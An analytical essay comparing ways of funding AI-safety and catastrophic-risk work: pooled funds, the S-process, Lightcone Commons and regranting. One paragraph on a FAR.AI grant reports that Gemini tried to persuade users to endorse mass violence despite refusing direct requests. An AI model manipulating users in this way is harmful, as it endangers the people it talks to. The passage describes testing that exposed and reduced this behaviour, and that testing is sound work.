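Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to major donors, but it also runs funds for donors who would rather leave the choice to its staff. The AI fund opened in late 2024 and had raised $8.6m by the time Longview began advising the $100,000 donors. It pays for research, engineering, recruitment, communications and advocacy, and can start new organisations as well as expand existing ones, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers the report on the fund's first grants only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000, so outsiders can't easily judge how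 well its staff have chosen.

The nuclear fund has a narrower scope. It pays for policy research, training for experts who might go into government, and unofficial talks between countries whose diplomats barely speak to each other. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* estimates that philanthropists worldwide spend about $45m a year on reducing nuclear risk, with less than half going to the work most relevant to a catastrophe. In a field that small, four full-time grantmakers can probably know most of the people worth funding. Longview also belongs to a consortium of nuclear funders and often shares the cost of grants with its partners.

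Founders Pledge covers every catastrophic risk and looks for projects that fall between more specialised funders. Its *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes ten grants, from about $40,000 to $400,000, many of them for talks between rival powers. One grant of $200,000 went to INHR, which brings together experts from the US, China and other countries for unofficial conversations that can continue when official relations break down. The grant steers those talks towards advanced AI and the dangers where AI and biology meet. A funder that worked only on AI, or only on pandemics, might leave this work to others. Founders Pledge calls the talks one of the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of these risks, but that is hard to check, because a useful private conversation may leave no public trace.

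The largest grant, $400,000, was for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started. Christian Ruhl, who helped run the fund, had argued that philanthropists spend far too little on limiting the damage if deterrence fails. The fund's staff then developed a proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who is carrying out the project with Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute. Defenders of large foundations say temporary evaluators can't make this kind of grant, in which the funder decides that a project should exist and finds people to do it. The grant took up almost a quarter of the fund's giving for the year, so a pool of this size can make such grants only occasionally.

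The fund turned more towards AI in the first half of 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth about $1.16m. The largest, $500,000, went to a team at FAR.AI that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. The fund supplied $400,000 of this, and Founders Pledge's community gave the rest directly. The team had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests for the EU's AI Office.

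Founders Pledge also finds grants for donors who give outside its pooled fund. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three such grants from 2023 and early 2024, worth $5.7m in total. The fund gave away $3.6m from its launch to the end of 2025. The same specialists therefore moved more money by advising on three grants than through all of the fund's own grants, which may help explain why an organisation with good grantmakers would want them to spend their time on very rich donors.

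Astralis funds research, policy work and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and in Europe, regions that other AI safety funders have mostly left alone. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. It has a British organisation and a Swedish one. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, which could help a European grantee convince regulators that it is independent of American technology companies. This policy rules out the richest new source of money for AI safety, but Astralis has still grown quickly. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60m for the year, and it aims to give $100m in 2027.

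JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 and runs it more or less alone. Manifold (2025) said the donors who work with him give between $100,000 and $10m a year. The fund aims to pay quickly for new opportunities in AI governance, technical research and model testing, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Because one person is in charge, no committee has to meet before the fund makes a grant. The drawback is that the public can find out little about its grants. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47m, but its grants database itemises only 9% of that, and the fund's website is still a placeholder.

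Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund gives mainly to other funds. It began in late 2023, after donors told Giving What We Can that they weren't sure how to choose among the funds it recommended. Its researchers evaluate grantmaking teams and pay out the pooled donations every quarter to the teams they trust. Until this year they split the money evenly between Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, mostly for AI safety. In June 2026, for example, each received $68,672 and £37,835. A donor is two steps from the grantee, since Giving What We Can picks the funds and their staff pick the projects.

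### Who pays for the staff

Founders Pledge promises that every dollar given to its fund goes to grants. Its members and other donors cover the cost of running the fund. Longview's services are also free to donors, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. Separate supporters, including Open Philanthropy, have paid its operating costs.

Free advice makes a pool attractive, but it also means donors don't control whether the fund continues, because whoever pays the staff can move them to other work. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that the fund's $1.5m was only about 2% of what Longview directed in 2025, and that running a public fund covering several risks took sustained attention that Longview decided was better spent on major donors.

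Manifund records a 5% charge on grants made through Lightcone Commons, but none at Astralis or the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Tactical Opportunities Fund must be very cheap to run, whoever pays for it. It expects to give around $40m this year with about one employee, and even a cost of $400,000 for that employee would be only 1% of the grants. Astralis has twelve staff for about $100m. More staff can investigate each grant more thoroughly and catch each other's mistakes, so the fund with lower staff costs isn't necessarily better value. Giving What We Can's fund needs two sets of staff, its own researchers and the grantmakers they choose, but sharing one evaluation among many donors costs far less than each donor doing their own.

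### Many donors, one team

Pooling clearly reduces dependence on a single fortune, but how much depends on the size of each donor's share. Astralis has no dominant donor, but its donors' shares could still be quite unequal. The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If fifteen donors give equal amounts, it is 15. If one gives 30% and the other fourteen give 5% each, it is 8. In either case the fund would keep most of its money if any one donor left, whereas Coefficient would lose most of its money if Moskovitz and Tuna left.

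Astralis's staff still choose the grants, however many donors contribute. The donors have agreed to this, and a small donor who disagrees can do little except stop giving. A group that the staff have turned down is no better off because the money came from fifteen people instead of one. If those donors had each chosen grants separately, the group might have found one who liked its work, though most of them would have known much less about it than the staff.

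A grantee may also have trouble reaching the team. On 1 November 2026, none of Longview, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund had a general application form. Longview sometimes requests proposals on a particular subject, but had no requests open. Otherwise the staff find projects through their own research and contacts. This saves many people from writing hopeless applications, but it favours groups that the staff or their contacts have already heard of, and Coefficient has often heard of those groups too.

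The teams also overlap. Zhang's Manifund profile lists him as chair of the investment committee at Founders Pledge and as a speculation grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also sits on the advisory board of the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and someone with good judgement is useful in all of these roles. But if Zhang has doubts about a project, its founders might encounter those doubts at several funders that appear to be separate.

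Funders consult each other about particular grants, too. In the case Townsend examined, Longview heard about the project from another funder and then asked the project's previous funder what was good about it. This is sensible, because an earlier funder knows things that a newcomer doesn't, but it makes Longview's approval weaker evidence than if its staff had found and assessed the project entirely on their own.

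Cooperation also matters because of what practitioners call "funging", a form of displacement in which one funder's gift causes another to give less. Townsend reported that many Emerging Challenges Fund grants went to projects that someone else would otherwise have paid for, and that the fund was open about it. If Coefficient was ready to give a group $500,000 but gives only $250,000 because a pool supplies the rest, the group gains a second funder but has no more money than it would have had otherwise. Coefficient has $250,000 left for the next project on its list, so the pool's donors have in effect paid for Coefficient's next choice, even if they joined the pool because they wanted someone other than Coefficient to choose.

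Townsend didn't think displacement was necessarily bad, since Longview might be better placed to support a particular grantee. The outcome can be worse if funders don't talk, because each may hold back in the hope that another will pay, and the grantee gets nothing. Longview sized one grant to avoid this. Townsend thought donations to the Long-Term Future Fund were more likely to reach projects that would otherwise go unfunded, because it backed individuals and small new efforts. Longview tended to support larger organisations, which other funders were more likely to know.

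A fund that gives to other funds comes closest to spreading the grant decisions, as well as the money, among several teams. When Giving What We Can split its pool between Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, two teams with different tastes chose the grants. Giving What We Can had found no clear reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than at the other, and that is a fairly good reason to use both.

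This works only while there are enough good teams to choose from. With both of those funds closing, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). It does not want to put everything into nuclear policy, so it will hold at least part of the money it receives from October onward until it has evaluated more teams in early 2027. If none is good enough, it expects its own researchers to choose the grants, with advice from outside experts.

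## The case for funders sharing costs through competing evaluators

Donors to a pooled fund have to trust one team, while a funder in an S-process round can give several evaluators different shares of the money and change those shares until the round closes. Jaan Tallinn has been the main funder of rounds run this way since 2019. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he has helped direct about $150m to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

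### From application to grant

A round begins with written applications, each of which is automatically also a request for a speculation grant, a quick grant from one person's budget. These requests work as a first filter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Evaluators can admit applications without one, but rarely do. About 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025.

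Each of the twelve evaluators skims the whole list, picks applications to study and writes notes on them. They then draw a curve for each project showing how much good every extra dollar would do, rather than proposing a grant.

Suppose an evaluator thinks the first $100,000 for a respirator project would pay for a prototype and be worth 10 points per dollar, while the next $200,000 would pay for testing and be worth 6. They think a training course is worth 7 points per dollar, up to $300,000. With $100,000 to allocate, the evaluator would fund only the prototype. With $400,000, they would fund the prototype and the course, and with $600,000, they would also fund the testing. Evaluators need curves because nobody knows until the end how much money the funder will let each of them allocate.

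The evaluators then read each other's notes, meet, argue and revise their curves. Meanwhile the funder draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how useful the first dollar, or the three-millionth, would be if that person allocated it. The "S" stands for "simulation", because the software can show which grants would follow from any choice of evaluators. A funder considering whether to give an evaluator another $1m to allocate can see which grants would result.

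Once the curves are ready, the software allocates the money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the evaluators take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. If one evaluator's share has already paid for the respirator prototype, the others have only the testing left to consider, so nobody pays for the same work twice. The funder can then make final adjustments, as Tallinn could in 2025.

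All this suits a funder who, like Moskovitz, finds it hard to judge a foundation's staff from outside. An S-process funder can compare several people's views of the same applications, read their arguments, and give less to anyone whose reasoning seems weak. The funder can do this without firing anyone or studying 200 projects.

### Why one enthusiast can be enough

Because each evaluator has a separate share of the money, a project needs only one of them to rank it highly. If three evaluators have $300,000 each, and one thinks an unusual project is the best use of the first $200,000 while the other two think it is worthless, the project still gets its $200,000. A committee that averaged scores of 9, 0 and 0 would give the project a 3 and instead choose something that all three members had scored 4.

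The 2025 round shows how much the two methods can differ, because the fund also used an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that this average accounted for $3.58m of the $34.33m recommended, or about a tenth. FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got nothing from it but received $1.61m overall, almost all from the Freedom Track, three evaluators with a particular interest in preventing concentrations of power.

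Of the 88 grants on the published list, 30 were funded entirely by one track. MATS, for instance, got $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the others. A project could therefore get a substantial grant without broad support, though the figures don't show how often one person was decisive, since each track had at least three evaluators.

A group that Coefficient has rejected therefore gets a separate chance with each evaluator and needs only one of them to approve it. The drawback is that a harmful project can also get funded if just one evaluator misjudges it, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. A funder can give less to an evaluator who seems reckless, but only after noticing the problem.

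### How funders split the bill

The same method can divide costs among funders. When two funders on Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

Suppose Funder A brings $10m to a round and would give a project up to $150,000, while Funder B brings $5m and would give it up to $100,000. Both would fund the first $100,000, so they split it in proportion to their budgets, with A paying about $66,700 and B about $33,300. Only A would fund the next $50,000, so A pays all of it, bringing its total to about $116,700.

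Without a rule like this, both funders have a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts charity with investing, where people want to be first because early money buys the largest stake. A donor gets no such reward for going first, and one who goes last may find that somebody else has already paid and can spend the money on projects that nobody else likes.

| What happens | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
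|---|---|---|---|
| B pays first, then A tops it up | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| A pays first | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Both keep waiting | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| They use the sharing rule | $116,700 | $33,300 | $150,000 |

Compared with sharing the cost, A saves about $66,700 if B goes first, and B saves about $33,300 if A goes first. If each waits for the other to go first to get these savings, a project they both like may never start.

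Under the rule, a funder saves nothing by going last, because the software calculates both shares at the same time. If one funder changes a budget or a priority, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them have approved their grants. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka says he will bar anyone who doesn't. Sharing also leaves each funder more money for other projects. A was willing to spend $150,000 on this project, so B's contribution leaves A with $33,300 for the next one on the list.

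The rule depends on funders being honest. If B pretended not to care about the project, A would pay the full $150,000. B could also bring only $2.5m to the round and give the other $2.5m away elsewhere, which would cut its share of the first $100,000 from a third to a fifth. Mowshowitz thinks funders could game the system a little, but not without it being obvious. That is plausible among a few funders who know each other, but less so if hundreds of new donors join. A foundation could also stay outside the platform and wait to see what the round pays for.

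### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth

Most of the table below comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 total is slightly higher than the $34.33m recommended because some groups had already received speculation grants larger than their final recommendation.

| Year | Total, in millions of US dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | One round |
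| 2020 | 5.4 | Two rounds |
| 2021 | 19.4 | Two rounds |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Two rounds |
| 2023 | 42.3 | Two rounds, including $9.6m organised by Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 24.0 | A main round and a smaller one on safeguards in AI hardware |
| 2025 | 34.9 | One round |
| 2026 | 63.1 | Main Round only |

The fund has grown a great deal, though its total fell by more than 40% between 2023 and 2024. It also tends to give more than it expects to. In 2025, for example, it had estimated $10m to $20m.

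Tallinn was the largest but not the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in the second half of 2023, and the sole funder of its main rounds in 2024 and 2025. Moskovitz joined him in the 2026 Main Round. Tallinn gave $34.10m, almost exactly what he gave in 2025, so nearly all of the growth in funding came from Moskovitz's $29.03m. The effective number of funders rose from one to almost two.

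Applicants had little reason to expect the $29m that Moskovitz added to the Main Round. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its plans for 2026, it named only Tallinn as a funder and estimated that all its rounds, including three smaller ones on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, would distribute $20m to $40m in total. Moskovitz was able to add the money without hiring anyone because the fund had already built the software and recruited the evaluators. A new foundation would have needed much longer to give away that much carefully.

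The Survival and Flourishing Fund also tries to help donors outside its rounds. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists funding recommendations beyond what Tallinn had provided, so that other people could pay for them. The curves make this fairly easy, since they already show what the evaluators would do with more money.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund began making some of its grants as matching pledges, which depend on how much a group raises from other donors. To collect a $300,000 pledge in full, a group would need to raise $100,000 if the fund adds three dollars for each dollar raised, or $600,000 if it adds 50 cents.

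The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the pledges are meant to diversify funding, encourage donors who want to give more, and make grantees more independent and better able to raise money. Pledges made up $9.7m, or 28%, of its 2025 recommendations. For a few groups, they made up nearly the whole recommendation. Of the $1.61m recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.39m was a pledge, so it could count on only about $215,000 unless it found other donors.

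Applicants who accepted a pledge also got a boost in the allocation, because the software accounted for the outside money they would have to raise. This makes sense if the money is new. But a regular supporter who would have given $50,000 anyway can trigger a match without making the group any less dependent on Tallinn. If the supporter takes the $50,000 from another safety group, the match helps one group diversify at the other's expense.

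Pledges probably work best for organisations that already have some supporters and could find more with a little effort. A small group of researchers with no fundraiser may struggle to collect the money, even if the evaluators think its work is excellent. The fund lets applicants choose whether to be considered for a pledge, so such groups can opt out, though the boost gives them a reason to opt in.

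### Complaints from the 2026 evaluators

The S-process is only as good as the curves that evaluators draw. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by an evaluator in the 2026 round, argues that many evaluators drew bad curves, with too little training and poor software. The author likes the basic idea and is grateful to the funders, but describes the experience as bad for both evaluators and applicants.

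The fund told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work. The author found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. In one task, evaluators were to spend an hour rating their interest in some 150 to 200 applications, or roughly 20 seconds each. The 2026 Main Round comes to about $5.3m per evaluator, so an evaluator who kept to 30 hours would allocate around $175,000 an hour.

The software made this harder because it had many bugs, was awkward to navigate and sometimes deleted the author's changes. Applications were so long that the author thinks they read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries. The author would have preferred shorter applications that people actually read.

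The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, replied with several corrections. The edit log showed that one of the author's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three others had lost text, and the company offered to help restore them. The bug that had made the rating task impossible affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Evaluators had to skim about 200 applications but form opinions on only 50, and the software let them divide up the detailed work. Staff had chosen the applications' confusing short names, which the author had blamed on AI. The company also said it interviewed users, though the author had written that it apparently didn't.

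The reply also defended the long form on the grounds that a shorter one would attract more careless applications and leave evaluators less time for serious ones. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, whose applications can run to more than 100 pages, found the fund's form much easier, though it had many near-duplicate questions.

None of this resolves the author's worry about the curves. One experienced evaluator drew curves showing that no applicant could use more than $1.7m, and changed some of them after the author objected. If nobody had noticed, the software would have treated the cut-off as a considered judgement. An evaluator from the round commented that they might be the person in question and that the curves had made more sense in context, but they endorsed the whole essay.

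A $1.7m limit would have made little difference in 2025, when only one grant on the published list exceeded it, but it matters more in a round with nearly twice as much money. Other mistakes would be harder to spot. For instance, an evaluator might make the value of a project fall too quickly after the first $200,000, and readers of the results couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

Matching pledges caused more confusion. The fund explained the details only at the end, and the author suspected that several evaluators had left the settings at their defaults. Applicants also couldn't easily predict what accepting a pledge would mean for them.

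The author also thought evaluators paid too little attention to displacement and to runway (how long a group could operate on the money it already had). Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the groups it funds fully and support good projects that it won't fund. Evaluators who did this would achieve more with their money, but the groups they skipped would still depend on one funder. The fund's matching pledges are meant to reduce such dependence, so evaluators need to know which aim comes first.

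The author guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Even if the true figure is 80%, the loss on a $63m round equals about $13m of grants. The author still considered the fund a large net benefit, unless it was crowding out something similar, and credited it with keeping decisions responsive to the funders' views. The essay appeared before the funders had made their final decisions, so the author judged the grants partly on earlier rounds.

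Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about the fund. He too had spent more than 30 hours on each round, sometimes several times that, and felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. He wrote that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications and that the process was "clearly breaking down". But he found the tools better than before, with some improving during the round, and he thought the projects were good enough that he would gladly have given them far more money.

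Some of the strain comes from the field's growth. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in his first round, in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and by 2025 many good groups were outgrowing the money available. Evaluators now have to choose among more good projects than they can fund, using a method that worked when good projects were scarce.

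### Lightcone Commons

Habryka kept the core of the S-process for Lightcone Commons but dropped much of what evaluators had complained about. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, attend meetings or use a set method, and they can stick to subjects they know. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator for the first round, planned by default to skip anything outside his main interests. The software doesn't treat matching pledges specially, but applicants can still ask for one, and evaluators decide whether it makes the grant more worthwhile.

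Applying is also much easier. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* lists four required parts: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. The platform takes applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Grantmaking.ai as well, and evaluators can recommend groups that never applied.

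Letting evaluators specialise should produce better judgements, but it could leave gaps. A screening team reads each application when it arrives, but after that no evaluator has to assess it. Even a good proposal for a new way to detect pathogens might not be funded if none of that round's evaluators knew enough biology. Funders can fix this by bringing in their own evaluator, provided they know the gap exists.

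The first round's funders included Tallinn, Moskovitz, some smaller donors and two pooled funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to contribute about $2m each. A pooled fund can enter its own staff as evaluators and split the cost of grants it would have made anyway. In *Lightcone Commons*, the July post announcing the platform, Habryka expected the round to distribute about $20m. By 1 November, Manifund expected $45m. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round.

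New funders can join without committing money, see all the applications and almost all the evaluations, and leave if they don't like the likely results. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours, one who needs to get to know the evaluators should allow about ten, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. The arrangement could suit people who have recently become rich from AI companies and have little time for giving. Mowshowitz fears that without something like it, they will mostly make safe, conventional grants, or not give much away for years.

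A funder who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but can't stop other funders from paying for it. If Moskovitz doesn't want to be associated with a group, Tallinn can still fund it in the same round, so the group is less exposed to any one funder's worries about reputation. Habryka reserves the right not to handle a payment through his own organisations, and the funder would then have to send the money directly.

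Funders normally pay 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators they follow and 3% to the platform. On $45m, that would be about $2.25m. The fee is expensive next to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose single manager probably costs about 1% of its grants, but it covers payments and legal checks and gives the funder a choice of evaluators. An evaluator whom funders trusted with $5m would earn $100,000, enough to make the work worth doing properly and to bring good people back for later rounds. However, the fee also gives evaluators more reason to please funders.

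The platform is less private than a foundation. According to Lightcone Commons, all its funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can normally see an application, and any of them may consult outsiders about it. Applicants can leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it, but a biosecurity team would still have to describe its work well enough to interest an evaluator.

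Donors with narrower interests can use the platform too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and each application also enters the general round. Applicants fill out only one form, and Ought doesn't have to build a separate grant system.

Habryka chooses the evaluators, apart from those whom funders bring themselves, and can remove a funder if the final negotiations reach a deadlock. Tallinn is both a major customer of the platform and a major donor to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which runs it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give Lightcone $1.31m, including a $500,000 matching pledge. Because Lightcone depends partly on this money, Habryka could find it awkward to enforce the rules against Tallinn.

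## The case for giving individuals their own grant budgets

Regrantors have their budgets from the start, so one who meets a promising student at a conference can offer to fund the student's summer and be fairly confident of keeping the promise. An evaluator in an S-process round has to wait until the round ends before any project gets paid.

The main argument for regranting is that people who work in a field notice opportunities that a foundation's staff miss. Manifund, which has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023, argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A researcher who supervises students and reads drafts probably knows of one or two good projects that no funder has heard of. Those could easily be better than the last project a foundation funds, even if the researcher would choose badly with a hundred times as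 much money. A foundation could hire the researcher, but someone who leaves research gradually loses touch with the people who made their advice valuable.

In October 2023, one of Manifund's regrantors, Joel Becker, learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating to ask for a desk and access to AI models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2m. Few foundations would seek out a $7,200 grant. Longview, for example, rarely considers anything under $200,000, according to Manifund.

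Regrantors also decide alone, so they can act quickly and back unusual ideas more easily. A regranting programme should be easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage more staff to give away more money. The programme can give small budgets to new regrantors and increase them for those who choose well.

### The Future Fund's experiment

The largest test of regranting took place in 2022 at the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When the Future Fund announced the programme in February, it had invited 21 people. By early April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, most of them near the lower end. It set aside over $100m for a six-month trial. It paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants were, which it judged partly by whether the fund later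 supported projects they had funded first.

*Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund's regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m by mid-June. The fund had also tried an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. It also turned up more surprises, since staff thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and got in touch. Leach turned down a law firm and took a $175,000 grant to work on biosecurity policy.

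Staff also said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantors' opinions. The regrantors seem to have helped mainly by finding projects that staff liked once they saw them. This helps the donor, but it does less for a group whose approach staff already know and dislike.

About two thirds of the grants were for less than $50,000, but together they totaled only $2m. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for roughly three quarters of the money, including $5m to the nonprofit Ought for a research assistant it was building with language models. Regranting produced many small grants, but most of the money went out in sums that a foundation could have handled.

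More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their full budgets and received more. Beckstead and colleagues planned to review the quality of the grants after the trial, but the fund shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

### Manifund's smaller, public version

One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1m investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Its founder, Austin Chen, launched Manifund's regranting programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2m. Manifund publishes who gave what to whom, and why, whereas the Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private.

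Manifund's regranting programme is still small. As of July 2026, its *Where regrantors give* showed 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1m, or about $15,400 per grant. That total is a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors gave away in under four months.

For 2025, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000. The first ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the independent researcher Richard Ngo, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Manifund looks for people with good judgement, contacts that other funders lack, and ideally at least five hours a month to spare. It mostly avoids people who already have easy access to grant money, but it made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview. He could use the budget for grants that were too small for Longview or that Longview might not want to endorse in public.

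Between April 2025 and June 2026, this group made 146 grants totaling $2.0m. Many paid for a student's travel or a few months of someone's salary, and the smallest were for $50. But five projects received about 43% of the money. Forethought, which studies how the world should handle very advanced AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Nanda, who had asked it to apply.

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, got $135,000 from four regrantors. Manifund says it prefers other kinds of grant, and its guidance is that larger funders should already know about any organisation that has raised over $1m. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the $25,000 had not been meant for Lightcone. Two of the others explained that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual sources. They disagreed with larger funders about a well-known project, and having their own budgets let them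 act on that disagreement.

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. It later merged with Resolution, the nonprofit to which Coefficient gave $160m. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* estimates what Timaeus's first backers would have earned if it had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32m, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6m, more than the $5.2m that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

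The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Counting only Resolution's $108m base grant cuts the return to 36-fold and the value to about $5.15m, almost exactly what the whole programme had cost. The calculation also measures success by what Coefficient later decided to pay. Some of a regrantor's best grants may go to work that Coefficient never comes to like, and this method would count them as failures.

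Manifund is trying to raise $2m to $5m for its 2026 programme. With $5m, it might give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, which would leave $1m, presumably to top up the budgets of those who do well.

### How speculation grants get repaid

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to top up individual grant budgets automatically. Its 40 or so speculation grantors have about $20m between them, up from $4m when the programme began. After each S-process round, the fund adjusts each grantor's budget according to how highly the round's evaluators rated that person's grants.

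The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains the method with an imaginary grantor, Alice, who gives the Beta Institute $50,000 from her $200,000 budget, leaving her $150,000. The institute's application then goes on to the next round, and the fund subtracts the $50,000 from the amount recommended in that round. If the recommendation is $120,000, the institute gets another $70,000. If it is only $30,000, the institute gets nothing more but keeps what Alice gave it.

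To work out Alice's repayment, the software uses the evaluators' curves to value her grant on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth $1. Suppose her $50,000 grant is valued at $33,000. Tallinn decides how much to spend in total on refilling budgets, and the software divides this among the speculation grants in proportion to their value. If Tallinn's total is three times their combined value, Alice's budget is refilled by $99,000, to $249,000. If the evaluators had valued her grant at only $10,000, her budget would have been refilled by $30,000, to $180,000. Alice never receives any of this money herself. If she is also an evaluator in the round, the software excludes her opinions when it values her own grant.

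This gives grantors a reason to look for projects that the evaluators will admire. They can still back something the evaluators are likely to dismiss, but their budgets will shrink if they do it often. Over time, more of the money will probably go to people who share the evaluators' tastes, which is good if the evaluators are right but means the fund loses some variety if they aren't.

Speculation grantors also have unusual power over applicants, because nearly every application that reaches the evaluators has already received a speculation grant. Habryka planned to drop the requirement for a prior grant in *Lightcone Commons*, which has its own version of speculation grants. According to Manifund, people called direct grantors can pay a project immediately and are reimbursed from the first money the next round awards to that project.

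### Many judges, sometimes one donor

Regranting is more likely to diversify who chooses the grants than who funds them. The FTX Foundation funded every budget at the Future Fund, and Tallinn funds all the speculation grants. In 2023 one anonymous donor supplied $1.5m of Manifund's roughly $2m, according to Manifund, and nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets. An applicant could approach 14 regrantors, but the effective number of funders was below two. If that donor had stopped giving, most of the regrantors would have had little left to grant.

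Donors may still be blamed for grants they let others choose, which is why Moskovitz gave up the idea of endowing an independent regrantor. Donors can avoid this by staying anonymous, but then grantees can't tell whose money they depend on.

One variant does bring in more money. In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 to donate to join as regrantors and grant their own money. Manifund handles the contracts and payments. It hopes to attract employees of AI companies, who often know the field well.

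The regrantors' judgement may be less varied than you would expect from their number. Manifund also wants to invite grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic this year, because even professionals come across good projects that are too small or too strange for their employers. The same person might then assess an applicant at both a foundation and Manifund, with more freedom at Manifund but presumably much the same opinions.

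### The unilateralist's curse

The main objection to regranting is the unilateralist's curse: a harmful project can get funded if just one grantor misjudges it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details get out even though nobody in the group is selfish and their average judgment of the danger may be correct.

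The risk that someone funds a harmful project grows with the number of grantors. If ten grantors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly funding it, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 40, the number of grantors who make speculation grants, it is 87%. In practice the risk is lower, partly because many grantors never look closely at a given project.

The risk also depends on how obvious the harm is. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of a project is its true value plus a random error. The table applies this model to three harmful projects, with the harm measured in multiples of a grantor's typical error (one standard deviation).

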